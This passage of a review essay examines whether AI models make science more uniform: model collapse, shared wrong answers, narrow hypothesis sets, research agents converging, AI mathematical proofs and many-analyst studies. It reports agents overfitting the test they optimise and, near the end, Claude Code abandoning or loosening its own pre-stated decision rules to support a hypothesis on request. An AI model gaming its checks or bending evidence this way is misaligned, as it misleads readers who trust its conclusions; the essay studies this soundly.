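Models can also influence later models unintentionally, because developers collect training text from the web, and models now write some of that text. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes "model collapse", the process that occurs when each generation of models learns from text written by the previous one. Rare content disappears first, and after many generations the output can become very uniform and bear little resemblance to the original text.

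Rare content can disappear even if every model learns the frequencies in its training data exactly. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions an unusual finding. A model that learns from these documents and writes a thousand of its own has a 37 percent chance of never mentioning the finding (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If the next model learns only from those documents, it can't recover what they left out. After ten such generations, there is an 84 percent chance that the finding will have disappeared. Real models also make errors, and Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations wrote some text that the original model would never have produced.

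Keeping a small amount of original text in the training data helps a great deal. Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, the first on Wikipedia articles and each later one on text generated by its predecessor. Performance got clearly worse when they kept none of the original text after the first round. When they included a random tenth of it in each generation, performance fell only slightly. In the example above, the lost finding would have a one-in-ten chance of returning in each generation.

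Critics also questioned whether developers would throw the original text away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proposed keeping the human text and adding model-written text to it. *Accumulating Data Avoids Model Collapse* tested this in three more settings, including fine-tuning language models, and found that deleting old data caused the collapse, which did not occur when the data accumulated.

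Theoretical results are more qualified. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that adding model-generated text to the original human text, rather than replacing it, can prevent collapse even as the human text shrinks to a tiny share of the total, provided that the models meet certain standard mathematical conditions. Without those conditions, collapse can happen arbitrarily fast even if the original text is kept. *Context Collapse* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that as little as 0.1 percent model-generated data can stop a model from improving. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* notes that this proof concerns a single round of training on data from a poor model, not a loss that builds up over generations. There is more agreement about the extreme case of training only on model-generated data, in which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) considers collapse inevitable.

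Even without collapse, rare ideas can become rarer in the training text. If one of 1,000 original documents mentions an unusual finding, and developers add 10,000 model-written documents that don't mention it, its share falls to one in 11,000. The finding is still in the training text, but a model is less likely to learn it or bring it up. If several developers train their models on the same text, those models will tend to miss the same findings.

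Bisht and colleagues worry that AI-assisted papers will cause such a decline in science. The risk seems greatest for reviews and other papers that only restate existing work. A model-written paper about a new experiment still adds a measurement that no earlier model could have supplied.

### Whether capable models are converging on the truth

A more optimistic explanation is that capable models become alike because they are all getting closer to the truth, which would be no reason for concern. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so better models should agree more often. For example, two models that are each right 95 percent of the time must agree on at least 90 percent of questions.

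But models getting closer to the truth doesn't explain why they share wrong answers, or why more accurate models shared them more often in the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues analysed.

Tempting wrong answers could explain part of this. As models improve and stop making careless mistakes, questions with tempting wrong answers probably account for a larger share of their remaining mistakes.

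Capable models might also agree because they converge on the best reading of the available evidence, even when that reading is wrong. In 1982, Dan Shechtman observed a crystal-like material with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory ruled out. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, but it later won him a Nobel Prize. Models trained only on the crystallography of 1981 would probably all have called such a material impossible, and the most capable models would have given the best arguments. If this explanation is right, models should agree on wrong answers mainly where the published record is misleading, and training a better model on the same record might not help.

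Ability can't fully explain shared blind spots, because models of similar ability differ in how many mistakes they share. Tieman and Markou found a modest link between similar text patterns and shared wrong answers, which remained when they controlled for the models' accuracy and how similar their answers were in meaning. The similar patterns could come from common training text, similar post-training or a common teacher model.

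The models in the forecasts that Spiro collected shared a bias toward "yes", which also fits poorly with the idea that models are simply approaching the truth. They may have learned this bias from human writing, but the evidence is weak. Their errors resembled those of earlier human forecasters, but the resemblance fell just short of statistical significance and disappeared in the 60 questions resolved after ChatGPT's launch.

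## Which hypotheses get proposed and which do not

Researchers can detect shared mistakes with an answer key, but nobody has a list of all the hypotheses that scientists should be testing. Researchers therefore look for missing hypotheses indirectly, by measuring how varied a set of model-written ideas is, comparing those ideas with what human scientists proposed, or hiding a known finding to see whether agents rediscover it.

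### Novel ideas that resemble each other

Early studies judged ideas one at a time. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write research ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible. Si and colleagues also noticed that the model's ideas lacked variety.

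Novelty ratings can't detect a lack of variety among ideas. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each be new compared with the literature and still be variations on a few templates. The ratings may not predict success either. The survey describes a later study that carried out both human and model ideas and found that those with high novelty ratings did not hold up.

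Bisht and colleagues measured variety across whole sets of ideas. They used 12 models (three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI) and 102 papers (50 on AI for materials science and 52 on biology). Each model read each paper in ten separate runs and proposed one new hypothesis per run. For comparison, the models also had to infer the hypothesis behind each paper from a summary of its experiments, a task with a definite answer. The two tasks produced 24,480 hypotheses.

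Bisht and colleagues compared the hypotheses using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists match, with 1 for a perfect match. The table shows the average similarities for new hypotheses.

| Pairs of new hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same paper, same model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
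| Same paper, two models from one provider | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Same paper, models from different providers | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Changing the provider changed the hypotheses much less than changing the paper did. In materials science, two hypotheses from one model about one paper were 0.33 more similar than hypotheses about different papers. Using two providers reduced that gap by 0.08, or about a quarter. In biology, it reduced a gap of 0.46 by 0.07, or about 15 percent.

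An average similarity doesn't say how many different ideas a set contains. Bisht and colleagues estimated this with the Vendi score, which is calculated in three steps:

- Put the similarities between all n hypotheses in a table with n rows and n columns, and divide every entry by n.
- Find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are n numbers that add up to 1 and measure how much of the set lies along each separate direction of meaning.
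- Calculate exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where the sum runs over all the eigenvalues.

If ten hypotheses are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0, so the score is 1. If the ten have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 0.1 and the score is 10. If every pair has a similarity of 0.72, one eigenvalue is 0.748 and the other nine are 0.028, so the score is about 3.1. The score is an effective number of different ideas, which differs from the effective number of independent sources used earlier for evidence.

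Ten hypotheses from one model about one materials science paper had an average Vendi score of 2.9, and taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised it only to 3.6. In biology, the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored only 6.5 in materials science and 7.4 in biology, so the practical maximum is well below ten. The Vendi score adds little independent evidence to the table because it is calculated from the same embeddings. Ten hypotheses with a similarity of 0.64 between every pair would score about 3.8.

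The instructions probably made the hypotheses more alike. The models had to start from a gap or open question identified in the paper, and a paper may identify only a few. They also proposed each hypothesis in a separate run, without seeing the others, so asking for ten different hypotheses at once might have produced more variety.

The experiment's main weakness is that it has no human baseline. Ten scientists who read the same paper with the same instructions would also tend to choose the same gaps. If their hypotheses scored 3.6, ten models would be about as varied as ten people, and the paper would be the main limit on variety. If the scientists scored 6, a field that relied on models would lose many ideas. But the models could be missing ideas even if the scores were equal, because the two groups could each produce three or four ideas with none in common.

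### Comparing models with human authors

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a human baseline. The researchers started with 121,640 preprints (papers shared before formal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's puzzle, the relevant background and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers discarded puzzles and background that gave away the hypotheses, then had 26 models propose hypotheses from what remained.

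Bao and colleagues sent authors five model-written hypotheses about their own paper, and 6,749 scientists took part. The scientists rated how novel, feasible and probable each hypothesis was and whether they would pursue it. After removing careless responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings.

Nineteen of the models answered directly, and their hypotheses clustered in a narrow range. The other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Their hypotheses varied more, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in variety between these hypotheses and those of the human authors.

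This result may explain part of what Bisht and colleagues found. They set half of their models to low reasoning for the materials papers, and nine of the 12 for the biology papers. More reasoning might have produced more variety.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't settle how much copies of one model vary. Each puzzle came from a paper by one team, so the study can't show how much ten teams would have differed on the same puzzle. It also pools seven reasoning models, and copies of a single one might vary less.

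Models can also propose varied hypotheses overall and still rarely propose a particular kind. Bao and colleagues looked for substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, such as the claim that a popular vitamin does not prevent heart attacks. These differ from the routine null hypothesis of a statistical test, which researchers usually hope to reject. Human authors proposed a substantive null in only 0.8 percent of papers, and every model did so far less often. In 90.6 percent of the cases where human authors had proposed one, none of the models did.

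Null hypotheses are rare, but a shortage of them would matter because they are one way scientists discover that a popular belief is wrong. If models proposed most hypotheses, scientists might run many studies that build on an effect and few that test whether it exists.

The gap remained when the models received the paper's introduction or could search the web. The shortage of published negative results probably contributes to it. Post-training is less likely to be the main cause, because base models did not consistently propose more nulls than post-trained models. The human authors may also have had an advantage, since some had probably seen preliminary results that pointed to no effect and the models had not.

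Even a varied set of hypotheses narrows when scientists choose which ones to test. The scientists in the survey preferred hypotheses that resembled their own work. A hypothesis's rated probability affected their willingness to pursue it about two and a half times as much as its novelty did. Knowing that a model had written the hypotheses may have made them more cautious, but it can't easily explain why they preferred some to others.

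Letting models choose would bring other problems. Bao and colleagues asked several models to rate the hypotheses on the same scales as the scientists. The models rated nearly everything as fairly good, and no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35. Two of the models also rated model-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own (7.30 to 6.20 and 6.67 to 4.36 on a nine-point scale). A research agent that ranks its own ideas could therefore discard few weak ones and prefer the kind that models tend to write.

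### Agents that search for days

A research agent can test an idea, see the result and change direction, so it might explore more widely than a model that answers once. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models. One was sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false belief. Typically, five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and posted their results on a shared forum. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 training methods.

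For each behaviour, one type of method dominated. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposals were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a published paper. For power seeking, 95 percent were to use preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

On two behaviours, the agents switched from their first choice to preference optimisation around the middle of the run, after it had started to give better results. Under a finer classification, the agents settled on one mechanism partway through most runs. On three behaviours, including privacy violations and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how success is measured), they kept trying different mechanisms to the end.

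This narrowing may have causes other than shared weights. The agents read the same survey of the literature and could see which methods led the rankings, so they had good reason to copy what worked. Human teams with a public leaderboard might also converge.

The narrowing seems to have done little harm to scores on the tests that Chen and colleagues used. How widely the agents explored did not correlate with their scores. Runs reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of the search, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the exploratory phase was the productive one. The early gains are weak evidence that exploration helped, because early gains are usually the easiest and the variety of methods declined only slightly over the average run.

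A more direct test forced the agents to be original. In two extra runs, an AI judge rejected any proposal it did not consider novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, and the new winners did at least as well as the earlier ones on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. In separate simulated conversations, the more novel method worked much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. These two runs show that the agents' usual choice is sometimes not the best one available, but they are too few to show how often.

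Human researchers did not provide the missing variety in this study. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the behaviours. The AI judge gave the human ideas novelty scores of 36 on sycophancy and 41 on power seeking, slightly below the scores of the agents' ordinary winners. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, and starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. However, the comparison favoured the agents, because only they could revise their methods after each test.

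*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss of variety. Its agents repeatedly edited a program, usually one that trained a small language model, and kept the edits that improved a test score. Over 500 rounds, the edited lines of code stayed as varied as before, but the number of different kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 percent. An agent might edit different files, for example, but adjust the learning rate each time, so someone comparing only the code would miss the decline.

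As the search narrowed, the reported gains became less reliable. By round 300, scores had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much on the test the agents were optimising for as on separate tests of the same ability. The agents were increasingly finding changes that suited that particular test.

He and colleagues then added two rules that favoured rarely used kinds of change and rejected proposals too similar to earlier ones. The share of the gain that carried over to tests not used in the search rose from 41 to 67 percent, while the agents' own score improved almost as much as before. This suggests that the narrow search caused part of the problem. Increasing the randomness of the model's choices had little effect.

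The two studies measured success differently, which may explain why they seem to conflict on whether a narrow search is harmful. Each agent in He and colleagues' study optimised a single score. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and failure on any of them reduced the whole score to zero. When those agents had only one benchmark to optimise, their methods did not generalise either. A broad test may therefore offset some of the harm from a narrow search.

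In both studies, the agents worked on improving language models. It is still mostly unknown whether agents in chemistry or biology narrow their search in the same way.

### Idea basins

Copies that work separately can still reach different results. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started eight agents with the same model, instructions and programming problem. Each agent improved for a while and then got stuck, with final scores ranging from 68.3 to 100. Extra computing time did not eliminate the differences.

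To see what the agents had been trying, Cai and colleagues rewrote each solution as a plain description of what it did. They then showed a language model three descriptions at a time and asked which of two was more like the third. They used the answers to map the solutions to five problems, placing similar solutions close together. The maps correctly predicted 85 percent of comparisons that had not been used to make them, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

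On the map, the eight agents' solutions fell into five clusters, and each agent mostly stayed near one of them. Cai and colleagues call these regions "idea basins" because an agent that enters one tends to keep refining the same approach. Agents may stay there partly because they are slow to give up a belief. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26 percent of cases.

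Idea basins have some benefit for research by copies of one model. Small random differences early in a run can send copies toward different approaches, so eight separate searches can find something that one long search would miss. Averaging 30 copies barely helped on the estimation questions discussed earlier, because an average includes every copy's error. But a search needs only one copy to succeed, provided there is a way to tell which one did.

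Cai and colleagues used this variation to improve the search. At intervals, they made four copies of the agent's files, gave each to an agent with an empty conversation history, and continued with whichever did best. They compared this with other ways of using the same amount of computation on 13 problems, scaling the scores so that 0 was the worst result and 1 the best. The new method averaged 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the best of four shorter runs and 0.47 for one long run.

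On 11 of the problems, clearing the history alone raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, trying several branches alone raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. An agent's earlier reasoning therefore seems to help keep it in a basin, and this cause is easy to remove. However, the map includes only solutions that some copy of the model submitted, so it can't show an approach that none of them ever tried.

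### Questions without a score

Many scientific questions have no score for ranking different approaches. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, warn that agents may then drift toward questions that are easy to investigate and persuade themselves that these are important. Looking where it is easiest to look is called the streetlight effect, after a joke about a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

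Du and Chung tested agents on findings that human researchers had already made. They first divided the findings of three recent machine-learning papers into 10 to 12 parts each, then gave agents the research question and experimental materials from each paper but not the results. The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community of three Gemini agents, two Claude agents and one GPT agent. Each agent chose its own direction and could read the others' papers.

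Station's agents rediscovered 62.7 percent of the findings on average, while two other research systems, each running on a single model, rediscovered between 14 and 21 percent. Station's mixture of models may explain the gap, but so may the way it organises research, and this comparison can't separate the two. Station has a supervisor agent that discourages the others from abandoning a difficult question, and it makes agents reassess their work regularly. Without either feature, the share of findings rediscovered on one of the tasks fell from 75.8 to 57.9 percent.

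In tests on two papers, the agents tended to miss explanations that required them to build on an earlier result. The first paper studied a program that had learned to solve box-pushing puzzles. The agents usually found where the program represented its plans, but they never discovered that it planned both forward from the start and backward from the goal. The second paper studied how small neural networks remember and forget. The agents recovered only 41.9 percent of the findings, partly because they often tried to improve the networks' memory instead of explaining how it worked.

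This method can reveal blind spots that a similarity score can't, because it identifies specific findings the agents did not reach. But it covers only ideas that people have already had, so it would miss any hypothesis that neither people nor models have thought of.

### What scientists publish

Published papers offer another way to look for narrowing, because hypotheses matter to science only if someone tests them and reports the results. The largest study is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* has since accepted. The updated version covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

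Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, then placed papers in an embedding space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They measured the diameter of the region that each sample of papers covered. The typical diameter was 4.63 percent smaller for papers that used AI than for those that did not. The difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that used AI also led to 22 percent less engagement among the scientists who followed up on them.

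Hao and colleagues describe this as a contraction of science's focus, which is more than they measured. They compared AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total. AI research could be narrower without making science as a whole narrower. The narrowness might become a problem if most research used AI in the same way.

The study also provides little evidence about copies of language models. It mostly covers older machine learning, such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that analyse images. Its results for language models are preliminary. Scientists usually train the older tools separately for each project, so shared weights are unlikely to explain the narrowing. The main factor seems to be the availability of data, because AI papers concentrate on topics with plentiful data. A topic's popularity and funding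 had almost no relation to how much scientists used AI to study it. Using several different models would therefore not prevent this kind of narrowing if they all needed large data sets.

Individual scientists have little reason to resist it. Those who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Earlier adoption of new tools by productive scientists may explain some of this difference, but it remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

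Bao and colleagues studied more recent changes across 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science. They measured the share of abstracts that reported no null findings (findings that an effect, relationship or difference was absent). This share had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but afterwards it rose in both fields. It rose more sharply in medicine, where scientists use AI more. The range of topics in medicine also shrank after a brief expansion.

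The timing fits the shortage of null hypotheses in the models' proposals but doesn't prove that models caused the change. Researchers may have moved toward larger data sets, in which results that show no effect are rarer. To test whether models remove null statements when they polish a text, Bao and colleagues had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019. The proportion of null statements stayed the same.

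The two studies point in the same direction, but they are not independent. They share an author (James Evans), a database of papers, and the embedding model used to measure the range of topics. If that embedding model handles AI papers badly, both studies could be wrong for the same reason.

### The wave of mathematical proofs

The strongest evidence that models do more than repeat familiar thinking comes from mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's Claude models.

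OpenAI produced the largest single batch of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372 of them. The model fully solved 63 percent of these and solved special cases of another 27 percent. A model that could only reproduce what mathematicians already believed could not have produced these results.

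Some of the results surprised experts, including a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Calegari said nobody had imagined proving the weaker form without also proving the full hypothesis. The method was less surprising, since Leech and colleagues note that the proof's stated contribution is making two existing methods work together. Combining known methods can evidently produce surprising results, even if it produces no new concept.

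In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes one of his own techniques, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as possible. Few people know enough mathematics to make such connections, so a model can widen the search by applying a method in a field whose specialists rarely use it. But if everyone relied on one model, it might apply the same few methods everywhere, and problems that need other methods might stay unsolved.

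Fast checking is an obvious explanation for AI's success in mathematics. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, which makes rare ideas much more useful. If a model has the right idea in one attempt out of a thousand, a thousand attempts have a 63 percent chance of including it, and an automatic check can pick it out. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments has about a 1 percent chance of testing it, unless something ranks the idea highly in advance. Bisht and colleagues accept that mathematics is different for this reason and limit their argument to the natural sciences, where making and testing one new material can take months.

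Some of the most important results have come with formal checking. According to a Forbes report quoted on Slashdot, OpenAI published a machine-checkable certificate for each of ten results in August. Pagel (2026) notes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Alpöge published a 17-million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the day of the announcement.

OpenAI's October results don't look like the product of a huge search in which a checker picked out the few successes. They took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing time each, according to Leech and colleagues. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost all came from a single agent with a single prompt. Only 42 percent came with a complete Lean proof.

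Counterexamples made up only 21 percent of the October results. djbinder found a similar share, about a fifth, among AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. A counterexample is often easier to check than a long general proof, so we might expect most results to be counterexamples if easy checking were the whole explanation.

Fast checking may have helped during training, when a program can reward a model for correct answers, and may have helped the agents correct themselves as they worked. Outsiders can't easily tell, because OpenAI published the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results. Most plausibly, checking helps explain why mathematics is ahead of laboratory science, but the models have also become very good at finding proofs.

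However, people had already posed the problems in djbinder's count, and OpenAI chose which ones to give its model. The wave shows that models can find answers that people had missed, but it is much weaker evidence that they would have thought to ask the questions. It also doesn't show whether another developer's model would have solved some of the roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI published no result, or failed on the same ones.

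## Choices in data analysis

Scientists who have chosen a hypothesis and collected data still have to decide how to test it. To see how much these decisions matter, organisers of a many-analyst study give separate teams the same data and question, record what each team does and compare the results. Because every team has the same data, any differences in the results must come from the teams' choices or mistakes, not from luck in sampling.

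Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, ran one of the largest studies of how different teams analyze the same data. They asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether more immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau and colleagues then coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95 percent of the variation in the results remained unexplained.

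### Copies on the immigration question

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave this task to two research agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running on Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running on GPT-5.5). Each agent did the task 20 times with the same instructions and no memory of earlier runs. In every run, it wrote a plan, carried out the analysis and chose a verdict on the hypothesis.

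The table compares these runs with 20 of the human teams, drawn at random. A specification is one complete set of choices that produces an estimate. A significantly negative estimate supports the hypothesis.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average specifications per team or run | 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Estimates significantly negative | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| Estimates not significant | 59% | 77% | 61% |
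| Estimates significantly positive | 19% | 4% | 16% |
| Typical similarity of two specifications | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

Most estimates in all three groups were too close to zero to be significant. Neither agent's estimates differed significantly from the human ones on jobs, unemployment or income differences. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the variety of human methods and that Claude Code exceeded it.

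For Codex, this is true of the number of specifications but not of how much they differed. The similarity in the last row is the number of choices two specifications share, divided by the number of distinct choices in the two combined. If each makes 20 choices, a similarity of 0.45 means they share about 12, and 0.70 means they share 16 or 17. More than 90 percent of the Codex pairs come from different runs, so separate copies of Codex resembled each other more than separate human teams did. Claude Code's specifications were as varied as the human ones, and it ran about three times as many.

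Of 174 possible decisions, 32 appeared in the human specifications but in none of the agents'. They included adding Hungary, Poland or Russia to the sample, and a family of methods for estimating an underlying attitude from several survey answers. The agents had instructions to focus on advanced welfare states, which may explain the missing countries. Although different developers built the two agents, their specifications resembled each other (0.55) more than Claude Code's (0.38) or Codex's (0.45) resembled the human ones.

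The survey asks separately about six areas of policy, and a researcher can analyse each answer or combine several into a composite score. The clearest shared departure from the human teams was on the composite score, where both agents' estimates differed significantly from the human ones in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents built the score from a more uniform set of questions, while human teams combined different questions for theoretical reasons. They did not test this explanation, and the instruction to include all six questions may have encouraged the agents' uniformity. Still, comparing Claude Code with Codex would not have revealed the difference, because both departed from human practice in the same way.

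The similarity figures are approximate because Alizadeh and colleagues coded the agents' choices with automatic text searches, which they describe as approximations. For example, their table of decisions records no Claude Code specification that includes both measures of immigration, although they report that its main specification included both.

### Whether other studies agree

Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, found much more uniformity. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same instructions that 164 human teams had received in an earlier study, which tested six hypotheses about trading in European stock-index futures. This produced 158 AI estimates, according to a post by Menkveld (2026) also titled *AI "Errors"*. The table shows some of the choices for the hypothesis about market efficiency.

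| Choice | Human teams | AI runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave extreme values untreated | 66% | 100% |
| Fit a trend over time | 36% | 100% |
| Average the relative changes | 58% | 0% |
| Analyse yearly figures | 45% | 75% |
| Analyse daily figures | 32% | 1% |

The model may have left extreme values alone because it never saw the data. It received a description of the data and wrote code, which the researchers ran on their own computers. An agent that could look at the data might have noticed the extreme values.

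The results were less uniform than the choices. Huang and colleagues report that AI estimates were more tightly clustered than human ones on all six hypotheses, but this comparison replaces each reported estimate with the one implied by a short list of key choices. In the reported estimates, the middle half of the AI results covered a narrower range than the middle half of the human results on three hypotheses, about the same range on one, and a wider range on two.

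The AI runs' uniformity was also partly an improvement, because they avoided a biased method that some human teams used. Those teams averaged daily relative changes and scaled them up to a year, which gave some estimates below −100,000 percent. A narrower spread can therefore mean that copies avoided the same bad method, rather than that they share a blind spot.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran a similar study on American stock-market data with 150 copies of Claude Code, 100 on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. All of them fitted a trend, and none used the relative changes that most human teams in the earlier study had preferred. Gao and Xiao point out that their instructions asked for an average change per year, which favours a trend. That explanation works less well for GPT-5.2, because 58 percent of the human teams given the same instructions chose relative changes.

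The Claude copies disagreed on other choices, often splitting by model. All 50 Opus copies measured market efficiency with one standard statistic, while 87 percent of the Sonnet copies used another. Much of the variety therefore came from using two models and would not have appeared in a study that used only Opus.

The hypothesis about trading volume shows how this could mislead a reader. Copies that measured volume in dollars found it rising by 6.1 percent a year, while copies that counted shares found it falling by 4.6 percent. This choice accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the answers. Sixty of the 150 Claude copies counted shares, compared with 34 of the 35 Codex copies that Gao and Xiao tested separately. The middle half of the estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points for Claude and 1.7 for Codex. If everyone used Codex, hardly anyone would notice that the direction of the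 trend depends on how one measures volume.

Omitting a defensible analysis choice can also make a published finding look more robust than it is. Gao and Xiao had one developer's model list the defensible ways to analyse ten published studies and run many of them, then had another developer's model repeat the exercise. For one study, the second model never proposed controlling for a trend that began before the change being studied. The published conclusion held in 46 percent of its analyses, compared with 10 percent when the first model included that control.

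Copies are likely to vary less when they can see each other's work. When Gao and Xiao showed their agents the five top-rated reports, 87 percent of the agents that had measured volume in dollars switched to shares, and 68 percent of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. The agents gave no analytical reason for switching, so the switches look like imitation. In trial runs where the agents were not isolated, some found and copied other agents' output.

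The largest study, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), found more variety. It collected 4,946 runs from four models on three data sets. One came from a study of whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, in which 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence of bias. The others concerned television news and political views, and the effect of AI on programmers' speed. Even among the 3,303 runs that passed an AI check of their methods, the conclusions varied widely, and on the television data some estimates were positive and others negative. However, these runs mix several models and several versions of the instructions, so the spread overstates how much identical copies differ. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (Cui and Alexander, 2026) did find differences between runs with identical settings, but the models' estimates also tended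 to differ from a human analyst's in particular ways.

All these comparisons depend on which choices the researchers count. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that in Bertran and colleagues' study, about a third of the 1,120 items recovered from the agents' analyses did not fit the fixed list of choices, and that one unlisted decision changed a conclusion. The immigration study's list came from human work, so it could miss new methods that make the agents more varied or habits that make them more alike.

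The immigration study shows that copies of a model can choose different analyses, but not that they usually do, because it covers only one question and two agents, which behaved quite differently from each other. The instructions may also have encouraged variety by describing the task as part of a many-analyst study whose organisers wanted to see how choices lead to different results.

The agents' estimates were close to the human ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. The human study appeared in 2022, so the models' training data probably included its findings, and the instructions mentioned an earlier study that found no general effect. Bertran and colleagues saw in pilot runs that some agents recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. This evidence and the finance studies suggest that copies vary on some choices and nearly all agree on others, and that nobody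 can yet predict on which choices they will agree for a new question.

### From estimates to verdicts

Alizadeh and colleagues separate the design of an analysis, such as its measures, sample and statistical model, from the verdict, which is the conclusion about the hypothesis that an analyst draws from the estimates. Varying the design shows how much a result depends on the method, but varying the rule for reaching a verdict is less useful because it lets an analyst choose the conclusion after seeing the estimates. Human teams don't follow a strict rule either. In Breznau and colleagues' study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

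Alizadeh and colleagues tested two ways of influencing the agents. They first told the agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The agents changed some of their methods, but their average estimates hardly moved. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. By contrast, human teams with anti-immigration views reported slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams.

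The other prompt asked the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. The number of runs in which Claude Code supported the hypothesis rose from 2 out of 20 to 18. Its estimates barely changed, with the share that were significantly negative rising from about 19 to 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Codex's support rose only from 3 runs to 5.

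Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to leaving out decision rules, such as a rule that at least four of six estimates must be significantly negative. This can explain only part of the change, because the number of plans without a rule rose only from 9 to 12. Since 18 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis, at least 6 of the 8 that stated a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 that stated one under the neutral prompt. Some of these runs loosened their rule, and probably most of them ignored it, since only two of the 20 conclusions cited a rule set in advance.

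In one sense, Claude Code did what the user asked. The harm comes when a reader sees the conclusion but not the instruction. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) makes a related distinction between an analyst's ability to find the truth and a willingness to let something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. A more capable model would not necessarily be better at resisting such an instruction.

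Bertran and colleagues also found that instructions can change the agents' verdicts. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. But support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when they encouraged the agents to search for a supportive analysis than when they called the hypothesis implausible. The AI check rejected 57 percent of runs with the most aggressive instructions and 23 percent of runs with neutral ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

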